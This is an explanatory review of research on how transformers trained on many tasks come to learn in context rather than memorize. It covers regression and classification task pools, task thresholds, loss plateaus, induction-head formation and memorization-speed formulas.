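# Why transformers trained on many tasks learn in context instead of memorizing: learning speeds and competition between solutions

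## Two solutions to the same training task, and the puzzle they pose

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to solve a task from information in its input, without any change to the network. For example, a language model learns in context when it is given three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth. To find out where this ability comes from, researchers train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, which lets them control exactly what each network is trained on. In these experiments, a network trained on only a few tasks memorizes them and fails on any other, but a network trained on enough tasks learns a general method that works even on new ones. This is puzzling because memorizing the larger set of tasks would have fit the training data at least as well.

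### Transformers and training

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols or numbers, represents each position as a vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention lets a position use information from earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as essentially a weighted sum of the vectors in the context, with larger weights on those that best match the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, and it can store a fact about the current symbol without using the context. Any solution that does use the context needs attention, because only attention moves information between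 positions.

The network's weights, numbers that start out random and are adjusted by training, determine what both parts compute. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers; in the regression experiments below, it is the average squared error. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For a batch of training sequences, it computes which change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with a new batch. It follows the local slope, so it isn't guaranteed to end at the lowest loss the network could reach.

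### The task pool and the two predictors

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear regression with a new task for every sequence, so the networks had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) kept the rest of the setup but drew K tasks before training and built every training sequence from that pool.

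A task is a vector w of D slopes. In each sequence, the network sees up to N examples, each an input x and a target y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The inputs and noise are new in every sequence, but w comes from the pool. One test after training uses new sequences from the pool's tasks. The other uses novel tasks, which are not in the pool but whose slopes come from the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

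The attraction of regression is that the best possible predictor for each test has an exact formula. For the pool it is the memorizing solution, which estimates the slopes as a weighted average of the K stored tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The inner sum adds up the squared misses that task i would make on the examples in the context. A task that fits well gets a large weight, and one that fits badly gets almost none. For novel tasks the best predictor is ridge regression on the context, the generalizing solution:

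ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X stacks the inputs in the context, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull toward zero, and it uses no stored tasks.

The memorizer and ridge are both Bayesian predictors. Each starts from a prior (an assumption about which tasks are possible and how likely each is) and updates it on the examples. The memorizer's prior contains only K tasks, while ridge's covers every possible vector of slopes. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) defines the same pair of predictors for two other kinds of task, so the contrast also exists outside regression.

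For example, suppose D is 1, so that a task is a single slope, and the pool holds two slopes, +1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25. The context has four points, all at x = 1, and the network must predict y for a fifth point, also at x = 1.

Suppose the model faces a new task with a true slope of 0.5, and the noise happens to be zero, so every y is 0.5. Slope +1 misses each point by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1. Slope −1 misses each by 1.5, for a total of 9. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives weights of e⁻² and e⁻¹⁸, and the first is almost nine million times the second. The memorizer therefore predicts almost exactly 1, while ridge predicts 2/4.25, or about 0.47. More examples of the same kind would bring ridge's prediction closer to 0.5 and the memorizer's even closer to 1.

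If the true slope is instead 1 and every y equals 1, the memorizer again gives 1.0, which is now correct, and ridge gives 4/4.25, or about 0.94.

| Context | True slope | Memorizer | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, y = 0.5 | 0.5 (novel) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Four points, y = 1 | 1 (in the pool) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One point, y = 1 | 1 (in the pool) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The last row shows the source of the memorizer's advantage. It only needs enough data to tell the stored tasks apart, and one point is enough here, whereas ridge has to estimate the slope from scratch. The memorizer is better on tasks in the pool at every context length, but the margin shrinks as the number of examples grows. On a new task, its error can be large, and more examples may not reduce it.

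The gap between the two predictors also depends on K. A pool of a thousand slopes would very probably contain one close to 0.5, and the memorizer would use it. With more dimensions, the pool must be far larger to cover the space this well. Until it is, the two predictors disagree on novel tasks, so an experimenter can tell which one a network resembles.

### Two senses of memorizing

The word "memorizing" covers two rather different things in this literature, and the regression case is an instance of only one of them.

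The other appears in the classification task of Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their pool consists of K items, each a random vector with a randomly assigned label of +1 or −1. The network sees 100 labelled items and then a target item without its label. During training, the target is always a copy of one of the 100. The network can find the copy and read off its label, or it can store the labels of all K items in its weights and ignore the context, which is called in-weights learning. Nguyen and Reddy use two tests to tell these solutions apart. In one, the items are all new, so stored labels don't help. In the other, the target has no copy in the context, so the network can't look up its label there.

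In regression, a memorizing network stores whole tasks and uses the context to identify which one applies. It needs the context because the same x has a different y under each task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) study the same kind of memorizing with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Their pool holds K chains, each a table of transition probabilities. A memorizing network works out from the sequence so far which chain produced it and looks up that chain's table. A generalizing network counts the transitions in the sequence and predicts from the counts. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park and colleagues (2024) call the first approach retrieval and the second inference.

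Researchers studying full-size language models had already made much the same division. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguished recognizing a familiar task from learning a new one, and *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) modeled both mathematically.

The distinction matters because a network that retrieves whole tasks is learning in context, in the ordinary sense. It handles sequences it has never seen, and its answers improve as the context grows, while its weights stay fixed. Good performance on new sequences from old tasks therefore doesn't show that a network generalizes; only tests on new tasks can. The two senses also require different parts of the network. An MLP alone can store item labels, but Gibson and colleagues found that retrieving a chain by its transitions required attention and MLPs in both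 layers of their network.

A single network can also learn both solutions. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that a single small transformer could use retrieval on the pool's tasks and a separate, extrapolating computation on novel ones. The extrapolating computation appeared only when K was large enough.

### The task threshold

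Raventós and colleagues set out to find how large K must be. They used eight-dimensional tasks, contexts of up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and vectors of 128 numbers. They trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, for a total of 128 million sequences regardless of the size of the pool.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error was close to the memorizer's, which was very low on those tasks and high on novel ones. With more training tasks, the network behaved less like the memorizer and more like ridge. Its loss was then much lower than the memorizer's on novel tasks, but higher on the training tasks.

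That drift alone is weak evidence, because at a fixed number of sequences a larger pool means fewer sequences per task, and the network may not have had time to memorize. So Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the batch size, leaving the pool alone, to give the network more training on the same tasks. The extra data pushed the network toward memorizing them only up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Beyond that threshold, it made the network more like ridge, even on the pool's own tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size put the threshold in the same place. The network already had plenty of data there, since with 32,768 tasks it had trained on nearly 4,000 different sequences per task before the first doubling.

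This threshold concerns the direction in which further training moves the network. Networks trained on much smaller pools already beat the memorizer on novel tasks. Later authors often use "threshold" to mean the pool size at which a network first does well on novel tasks, so their numbers may differ from this one.

A smaller network, with 4 layers and vectors of 64 numbers, had a lower threshold, at about 2¹¹·⁵ or 2,900 tasks. Raventós and colleagues could train this network for much longer, up to two million steps at double the batch size, and the threshold did not move. Below the threshold, the network approached ridge early in training and then turned back toward the memorizer, while above it the distance to ridge kept falling, along nearly the same curve as for a network with an unlimited supply of tasks. They acknowledge that every run was finite and that the step size shrank to zero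 by the end. The experiments would therefore have missed a turn back toward the memorizer that came very late.

A network that stored the training tasks imprecisely would have a prior made of K blurred points instead of K sharp ones, and the blur alone would make it do somewhat better on novel tasks. Raventós and colleagues built this blurred memorizer and gave it the amount of blur that worked best on novel tasks, but the transformer still beat it. This rules out the simplest explanation based on imprecise storage, though not every explanation that involves storage. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, as one would expect if storage capacity mattered, but widening the large network did not. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold.

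The threshold also grew, but only in proportion to the dimension of the tasks, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so the networks cannot have generalized just because the training tasks covered it. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) mathematically derived a similar transition, with K growing in proportion to dimension, for a simplified transformer with linear attention and no MLP. This supports the finding only in part. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that such models cannot express the full memorizing solution, so training them does not involve selecting between the two solutions, as it does in a real transformer.

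### The puzzle

In regression, the memorizer is by construction the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the pool, so ridge can at best tie with it. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification task the two solutions do tie, because the answer is always in the context and can also be memorized. The training loss never favors the generalizing solution, and training includes no novel tasks. Turnbull and Simon call generalization under these conditions "rather paradoxical".

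Why, then, does a network ever learn the generalizing solution? An explanation must also account for why the number of training tasks matters so much, why networks trained on few tasks memorize instead, and whether generalization lasts, since some networks lose it as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Even if a network fails to memorize because it cannot store everything, it could learn countless other solutions, most of them useless on novel tasks. Limited capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why it learns the one that matches the process that generated the data.

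According to the storage account, the network generalizes because it cannot store a large pool of tasks. According to the speed account, it could store the whole pool, but memorizing takes longer as the number of tasks grows, and above some number the network learns the generalizing solution first.

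## Why general in-context learning arrives late and suddenly

The speed account depends on how long a network takes to learn the generalizing solution. In training runs, the loss plateaus for most of that time and then drops sharply.

Language models show the same pattern. Olsson and colleagues (2022, Transformer Circuits Thread) found that these models acquire most of their in-context learning in one brief phase of training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late positions in a text. In the same phase, the models form induction heads, attention circuits that find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and read what followed them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places the phase at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of training in the models Olsson's group studied. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and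 abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) reduced the problem to a small attention-only network and described the induction head with just three parameters. Two later models can be used to calculate how long the plateau lasts.

### A model with two separate parts

The simpler of the two is from Nguyen and Reddy and concerns their classification task, in which the N labelled items in the context include a copy of the target. Each position in the context holds an item together with its label, so a single attention layer can find the copy and read its label. Their transformer has one attention layer followed by an MLP. When the pool is large, its accuracy on novel items stays at chance for a long time and then jumps to nearly 100%.

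To explain the jump, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the transformer with a minimal model in which memorizing and generalizing happen in separate places. The MLP receives only the target item x, so all it can do is memorize labels. It outputs a logit, z_MLP, a number that is positive if the MLP favors the label +1 and negative if it favors −1. The attention head receives the context and outputs a logit of its own:

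z_ATT = w · Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, where aⱼ is proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x)

Here ℓⱼ is the label of item j, and aⱼ is the share of attention on that item. The shares add up to 1. The model adds the two logits and uses the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to convert their sum z into a probability for the label +1.

The attention head has only two adjustable numbers. The sharpness β controls how strongly attention concentrates on items that resemble the target, and the readout strength w controls how much the result counts in the prediction. The items are long random vectors, so xⱼ·x is close to 1 for the copy and close to 0 for everything else. The copy's share of attention is therefore

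e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

With 100 items and β = 0, this is 1%, the same as for any other item. It reaches one half only when β is about 4.6. The generalizing solution needs both w and β to be large. If w is zero, the model ignores the context, and if β is zero, it gets only the average label from the context.

Nguyen and Reddy assumed this division of labor rather than deriving it from the transformer, so the case for it depends on whether its predictions hold in the transformer.

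### Why nothing seems to happen at first

Training starts with w and β both near zero. In that region, and for a pool much larger than the context, the loss is approximately

L ≈ L_MLP − (c₁/N)(e^β w − c₂w²/2)

L_MLP is the loss the MLP would have on its own. c₁ is the probability the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over the pool. It starts at 1/2, when the MLP is guessing, and falls toward 0 as the MLP memorizes. c₂ also depends only on the MLP, and rises from 1/2 toward 1. The division by N is important because it reflects that only one of the N items in the context is useful, so small changes in the attention head hardly affect the loss.

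Gradient descent moves each number at a rate given by the slope of the loss:

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

At the start w is zero, so β doesn't move, because sharper attention can't help while the model makes no use of what attention returns. But w does move, because even with attention spread evenly, the average label in the context includes the label of the copy and is therefore shifted very slightly toward the right answer. Giving this average a little weight slightly improves the model's predictions. Once w is above zero, sharper attention improves them too, so β also rises. A larger β increases both growth rates through the factor e^β, so growth in either number accelerates the other.

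Both rates also contain c₁. If the MLP memorizes the pool, it leaves less error for the attention head to correct, so the head learns more slowly. During the plateau, the head barely slows the MLP's learning in return, because the head has so little influence on the loss. The next section covers how the time needed to memorize depends on K.

### Calculating the length of the plateau

Suppose the pool is unlimited, so that the MLP cannot memorize anything and c₁ stays at 1/2. Early in training, c₂w is small compared with e^β and can be left out. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives dβ/dw = w. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, it follows that

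β = β₀ + w²/2, or w = √(2(β − β₀))

Substituting this into the second equation leaves an equation for β alone:

dβ/dt = (1/2N) √(2(β − β₀)) e^β

Integrating from β₀ to infinity gives the generalization time:

t = N √(2π) e^(−β₀)

For 100 items, this is about 250 time units if β₀ = 0, 413 if β₀ = −0.5 and 152 if β₀ = +0.5. Only the ratios between these times are meaningful, because a time unit corresponds to a fixed number of training steps that the theory does not determine. The approximation also makes the plateau a little too short, since keeping the c₂w term would lengthen it by roughly a tenth when β₀ = 0.

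The same calculation explains why the end is sudden. These are the values it gives along the way for N = 100 and β₀ = 0:

| Time | β | w | Attention on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 130 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.3% |
| 211 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.7% |
| 239 | 2 | 2.00 | 6.9% |
| 247 | 3 | 2.45 | 17% |

After 239 of the 250 units, about 95% of the way through, the copy still gets only 7% of the attention. The loss curve is nearly flat for most of this period, even though w and β grow throughout. The approximation assumes that e^β is small compared with N, which is already less true in the last row.

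Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found such hidden progress in real, mostly shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The attention pattern improved during the plateau, before the loss fell. Intervening directly on attention changed the plateau's length considerably, which is good evidence that slow learning in the attention layers causes the delay. During the plateau, the networks often had a partial solution, as Nguyen and Reddy's model does when it uses the average label. Their output also tended to be repetitive, and their internal vectors for different symbols became nearly parallel. The repetition and near-parallel vectors also appeared early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo.

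### Testing the formula

Nguyen and Reddy tested their predictions on the original transformer. They drew new items and labels at every training step to rule out memorization, and recorded when accuracy on novel items first passed 95%. For each context length, they trained about 100 networks with different random starting weights. The median time grew in proportion to N, as the formula predicts. It also grew linearly in a two-layer transformer.

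The times also had a long tail, with some networks taking far longer than is typical. The formula implies this too, because β₀ appears in an exponent. Suppose β₀ varies between seeds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The median network then needs 250 units of time, while a network with β₀ two standard deviations above the mean needs 92 and one with β₀ two standard deviations below needs 681. Ordinary variation in the starting weights therefore produces a few very slow runs. Many other mechanisms would also produce a long tail, however, so the linear growth with N is stronger evidence for the formula.

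A third test changed the data in a way that looks harmless. In the ordinary task each label is random, so a context of 100 items might contain 53 positive labels and 47 negative ones. Nguyen and Reddy instead gave every context exactly 50 of each. The copy is still there, and finding it still solves the task perfectly. But the average label is now always zero and no longer leans toward the right answer. The approximate loss becomes

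L ≈ L_MLP − (c₁/N) w (e^β − 1)

The starting point, w = 0 and β = 0, is now a saddle point, where the slope is zero in both directions but the loss falls along some directions and rises along others. The loss falls if w and β both become positive, which leads to the generalizing solution. It also falls if both become negative, in which case attention shifts away from the copy and the model reverses the labels it reads elsewhere. This helps a little, because if the copy's label is positive, the other 99 items contain 49 positive labels and 50 negative ones. Which way the network goes depends on the initial values of w and β.

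The transformer did fail much more often on this data than on the ordinary data. Nguyen and Reddy trained at least 20 networks for each pool size and counted a network as successful if its final accuracy on novel items was above 75%. The pool had to be much larger before generalization became common, and some networks got stuck at intermediate accuracies, which had not happened on the ordinary task. Removing the average label often prevented the network from learning to find the copy, even though the average label barely helps solve the task and a network that has found the copy doesn't need it.

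### How an induction head forms

The classification task makes generalizing unusually easy because each item and its label are in the same vector. In text and most other sequences, the network has to connect a symbol with the one that came after it. Gibson and colleagues studied this harder case with their ten-state Markov chains. For each state, they drew the ten probabilities of the next state at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely.

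Their two-layer transformer soon learns to predict the next state from how often each state has occurred in the sequence, ignoring the order. If the pool is large enough, it stays there for a while and then switches abruptly to the generalizing solution, counting transitions. (On a small pool it moves from the frequencies to memorization instead.)

It counts transitions with an induction head, which needs both layers. Take the sequence B A C A B A C A, where the current state is the final A. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous one and copies its state, so the first C is marked as preceded by A. In the second layer, the final A attends to every position marked this way, and these positions hold C, B and C. The head averages them and predicts C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

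Neither half of an induction head is much use alone, because the second layer has nothing precise to match against until the first layer stores the previous state, and storing it achieves nothing unless the second layer uses it. Olsson's group tested whether this dependence matters in language models by building the first half's contribution into the attention computation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Making induction heads easier to form therefore moved the transition, which is better evidence that their formation sets the timing than removing a head from a trained model would be. Removal would only show that the model has come to rely on the head.

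### Two weak biases that end the plateau

To find out how the halves get started, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until they could solve for its behavior. All ten states are statistically alike, so many of the weights must behave identically, and a single number can represent each group. Two numbers dominate the transition. One, δ, is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous position. The other, which they also call β, is how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Both are near zero on the plateau.

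A rough calculation suggests that only the product of β and δ affects the loss there. The plateau would then be a saddle point, as in the equal-label task, and the network could just as well drift toward negative values of both. In practice it reliably finds the induction head. A more careful calculation shows why, since the loss near the plateau is in fact

L ≈ L_plateau − c_β β − c_δ δ

with both coefficients small but positive. Each comes from a weak statistical bias in the data.

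The bias in δ arises because a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it just left. With random transition probabilities, the chance of being back in the same state after two steps averages 10.8% over the ten states, compared with 10% if the past made no difference. On the plateau, the first layer's output contributes directly to the prediction, so it helps a little if that layer gives more weight to the previous position. The coefficient is proportional to 1/N. The finished induction head does not use this direct contribution, because it uses the previous state only for matching.

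The bias in β arises because even an untrained first layer's output contains some information about the previous state. At each position, the output is an average of all the states so far. Suppose the current state is A and that C usually follows A. An A has probably come just before each C, so the average at that position contains slightly more A than usual. If the second layer attends more to positions whose average contains more A, its prediction shifts toward C, which is correct. The extra A makes up 1/10 of the average at the tenth position and 1/100 at the hundredth. Summing these fractions over the sequence gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about log N + 0.58, so the coefficient is proportional to (log N)/N.

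Near the plateau, β and δ both grow at a slow, steady rate. Once they are of order one, the loss drops steeply. β grows faster, so it determines the time to the transition, which scales as N/log N. Going from 256 to 1,024 symbols therefore makes the plateau about 3.3 times as long (using the exact sum in place of log N), compared with 4 times under linear growth. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP, both trained to predict only the state after the end of a fixed-length sequence.

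They also tested the mechanism by removing one of the biases. After generating each sequence, they replaced its second-to-last state with a newly drawn one. This removes the tendency to return after two steps at the point where the network makes its prediction, but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. Under the theory, β should still grow in proportion to time. Without its own bias, δ can grow only through its link to β, so it should start more slowly and rise with the square of time. Both happened in the simplified model. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a fit to the plateau's length, which could have another cause, because it is hard to see what else would change the growth of δ in this way without affecting β.

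The N/log N formula is less general than the mechanism behind it. Networks usually train on a prediction at every position, which changes the scaling to N/(log N)², and an experiment with plain gradient descent matched this. With AdamW, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's updates, the time to the transition hardly depended on N. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each symbol's position. Gibson and colleagues' main transformer uses both, so we shouldn't expect N/log N to describe it. They did find that the time to the transition in that network doesn't depend on K once the pool is large enough for the transition to happen.

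### Other tasks, other scalings

The length of the plateau depends heavily on the task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) returned to labelled items but put each item and its label in separate positions, which makes an induction head necessary. They proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer from zero weights involves only 19 independent numbers, whatever the network's size. In experiments, only three of these grew substantially: one for attention from a label to its item, one for matching the target, and one for the readout. Training those three alone gave almost the same learning curve.

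In this task the time grows as N². Muşat and colleagues proved that the readout always comes first, in a time proportional to N, because at that stage the model can improve by predicting the average of the context. Matching develops next, and it is slow because the untrained first layer returns only a weak signal for each item, of order 1/N, and the second layer still spreads its attention over the whole context, which adds another factor of N. Once matching works, the first layer learns quickly. Nguyen and Reddy's task avoids one factor of N by putting the label next to the item. The Markov chains are easier for a different reason, probably that their ten states recur constantly in a long sequence, while each item in Muşat and colleagues' task appears only once before the target.

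All three models start with a crude average over the context, and the readout of that average is what first causes attention to sharpen. Linear regression has a plateau with similar feedback but without that first step. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) exactly solves a one-layer network with linear attention. The network's prediction depends on products of two weights, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so learning starts slowly when their initial values are small. The network learns each direction of the input separately, in a time proportional to 1/s², where s is the variance of the input in that direction. A direction with half the variance takes about four times as long, so the loss falls in steps. The exact solution requires the tasks and the inputs to share the same principal directions. Like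 other models with linear attention, this one can explain a plateau but not why a network learns one solution instead of another.

For language models the effect of context length depends on the unit of measurement. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on ordinary text and found that the number of updates before induction heads appear is well described by

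U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the rule held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With batches of 16, it gives about 2,800 updates for a context of 1,024 tokens and 1,800 for 2,048. A longer context thus shortens the wait in updates, whereas in the small models it lengthens the wait or, with AdamW, leaves it about the same. Measured in tokens, though, the wait grows, from about 46 million to 60 million.

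This difference arises partly because a language model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer context also provides more training data per update. In the classification tasks, a longer context only adds more items to search through. Text also has to contain enough repetition for an induction head to be useful. Aoyama and colleagues found that no induction heads formed within a billion tokens of training when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. When they increased the share of passages containing repeated word pairs and held context length fixed, the heads developed faster and ended up stronger, but the point at which they first appeared did not change significantly.

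## How the number of tasks decides which solution is learned first

The time a network takes to find the generalizing solution depends on the context length and the starting weights, but not on the number of tasks, as long as the network has memorized little by then. Memorizing takes longer when there are more tasks. Nguyen and Reddy used this difference to explain the classification task in terms of learning speeds and to derive a formula for the task threshold K*, the number of item-label pairs above which the network generalizes.

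### The premises

The account assumes that the memorizing and generalizing circuits are largely independent and that each learns only from the error the other leaves. It also assumes that memorization slows down as the number of tasks, K, grows, and that the time to generalize does not depend on K when memorization is negligible.

The strongest of these assumptions is that the two solutions are independent. Nguyen and Reddy built this into their minimal model, but it would not hold in a network whose two solutions share parts.

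Given independence, the premise about leftover error follows because the model adds the logits of the MLP and the attention head. For any one sequence, the gradient of the loss with respect to either logit is as large as the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If the MLP already gives the right label 99% probability, the attention head's gradient is fifty times smaller than it would be if the MLP were guessing. Likewise, once the head has solved the task, the MLP's remaining error is multiplied by about e^(−w), where w is the head's readout strength. At w = 5 this factor is less than 1%, so memorization becomes very slow, though a penalty on the head's weights can eventually let memorization take over.

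In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved a very similar result for a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Their data contain common symbols, each with a usual partner that the network can memorize, and rare symbols that never occur twice. Suppose a share r of the symbols is rare, and a common symbol has an unusual partner in a share v of cases. Memorizing the usual partners solves all but a share r + (1 − r)v of the data. Once the network has memorized them, the average gradient on its induction head is multiplied by this share, if the vocabulary is large. With r and v both at 10%, the share is 0.19, so the head learns at about a fifth of its former rate.

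In Nguyen and Reddy's task both shares are zero, because the network can memorize every label it will meet in training. Once it has memorized the whole pool, its attention head has nothing left to learn from. Musat and colleagues also found some support for independence. Four numbers dominated the training of their network. In-context learning still worked when they kept only the three that make up the induction head, and in-weights learning still worked when they kept only the fourth. But that fourth number represents all the memorized pairs together, so their theorem does not cover how memorization time grows with K.

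Memorizing takes longer with a larger pool of items because each item is the target less often. Each training step in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments uses 128 sequences with one target each, so a given item is the target about once every 8 steps in a pool of 1,000 and about once every 78 steps in a pool of 10,000. The attention head doesn't have this problem because it has to learn that matching items have the same label, and every sequence is an example of that, whichever items it contains.

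### How memorization stops the attention head

The premises combine into a single condition. The MLP's average probability of the wrong label, c₁, multiplies the growth rates of both of the attention head's numbers, w and β. If we ignore a small correction, memorization therefore doesn't change the path the head takes toward the generalizing solution, only how fast it moves along that path. We can measure its progress with a clock that runs at speed 2c₁:

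I_K(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ c₁(t′) dt′

The head learns at its normal speed while the MLP is guessing and c₁ is 1/2. It learns at half that speed when c₁ has fallen to 1/4, and it stops learning if the MLP memorizes everything. With an unlimited pool, the head reaches the generalizing solution after a time of N√(2π)e^(−β₀), or about 250 units for 100 items and a starting sharpness β₀ of zero. With a limited pool, it needs the same total, but time spent learning at half speed counts only half.

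Nguyen and Reddy interpret the clock's final reading, I_K(∞), as the time needed to memorize a pool of size K. The name is a little loose. It isn't the moment when accuracy reaches some target, but the total training time weighted by the error that remains. The network generalizes if

N√(2π)e^(−β₀) < I_K(∞)

For example, suppose the MLP's error falls exponentially, so that c₁ = ½e^(−t/T). The memorization time is then exactly T. If T is 500, the clock reaches the required 250 after about 350 units, so the network generalizes 100 units later than it would with an unlimited pool. If T is 200, the clock never gets past 200, so the network never generalizes. Even at four fifths of the required time, the head gives the matching item less than 3% of its attention.

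### Finite or infinite: the test between speed and storage

Whether I_K(∞) is finite determines which account applies. If it is finite, the MLP can memorize the pool, and its error falls to zero fast enough that I_K levels off. The outcome then depends on which of the two times is shorter, and K* is the pool size at which they are equal. Nguyen and Reddy call this case differential learning kinetics.

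If the integral is infinite, the clock never stops and the head always finishes learning eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained, and the threshold is then the smallest pool for which the integral is infinite. Even a slight shortage of storage makes it infinite. If the MLP has no room for a tenth of the labels and guesses on those, c₁ levels off at 0.05 and the clock runs at a tenth of its normal speed. A head that would have needed another 100 units of time at normal speed then needs 1,000.

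Perfect accuracy on the pool does not guarantee that the integral is finite. An error that falls as 1/t goes to zero, but its integral grows without limit, like log t. For the integral to be finite, the error must fall faster than 1/t, and a finite training run can only suggest that it does.

Nguyen and Reddy point out that skewed data can also make the integral infinite, even when the network has enough storage. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the item with rank f is proportional to f^(−α). If α is 1 or less, they argue, rare items that the network has not memorized dominate the loss. For example, in a pool of a million items with α = 1, the 1,000 most common items account for about half of all targets. An MLP that has memorized only those 1,000 still has to guess almost half the time, so the integral keeps growing. This would explain earlier experiments, which Nguyen and Reddy cite,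 where skewed data favored in-context learning.

However, the integral is infinite only if the number of items is infinite. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes one of the simplest possible memorizers, a table that stores each item's label the first time it appears. With K equally common items, its error after n examples is about e^(−n/K), and its errors add up to K. With infinitely many items, where the f-th most common has frequency proportional to 1/f², its error falls only as 1/√n, and the total grows without limit.

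Hutter's formula implies that with a finite pool the table makes K errors in total, however skewed the frequencies are, because it makes exactly one error on each item. Skew only spreads those errors over a longer time. A Zipf exponent of 1 or less requires a finite pool, since otherwise the frequencies would add up to infinity, so for this ideal table the integral in Nguyen and Reddy's example is finite after all. This may make little difference in practice, because a training run can easily end before all the rare items have appeared.

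### Measuring how long memorization takes

To find K*, Nguyen and Reddy needed to know how c₁ falls during training, and they knew of no theory that predicts this for an ordinary MLP. They therefore measured it. They trained MLPs on their own, with no attention and no context, to memorize K random items with random labels. K ranged from 500 to 50,000. The MLPs had three layers, with 512 units in each hidden layer, and the training settings matched those of the full transformer. The integral came out finite across this range, and it followed a power law:

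I_K(∞) ∝ K^ν, with ν ≈ 0.7

The evidence that it is finite is strongest up to K = 10,000, where Nguyen and Reddy confirmed nearly perfect memorization. For larger K, the evidence depends on how quickly c₁ was falling.

A rough calculation also suggests that the MLP had more than enough capacity to memorize the labels. Each label is one bit, so the largest pool contains 50,000 bits, and the MLP has at least 290,000 weights. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that transformers can store about 0.5 to 1 bit of random data per weight. If the lower figure also holds for an MLP alone, the MLP could store almost three times as many labels as the largest pool contains.

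With an exponent of 0.7, a pool ten times as large takes only five times as long to memorize, so each item needs about half as many presentations. This is surprising because the labels are random and have nothing to do with one another, so the natural guess would be an exponent of 1. Hutter's table, for example, has a memorization time of exactly K examples if it guesses on items it hasn't seen.

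Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in transformers. They used 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some much more frequent than others. The networks generally memorized the rarer sequences later in training, but these sequences needed fewer presentations. In another experiment, they replaced all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer network memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

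Part of the explanation is that the attention heads learn to represent any sequence, old or new, in a form the MLP can easily store. That can't explain the exponent of 0.7, because the MLPs in the earlier experiment had no attention heads. The size of the effect also differs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the amount memorized per step grows roughly as t² to t⁶. If this also held for a pool of equally common sequences, memorization time would grow only as about K^0.15 to K^0.3.

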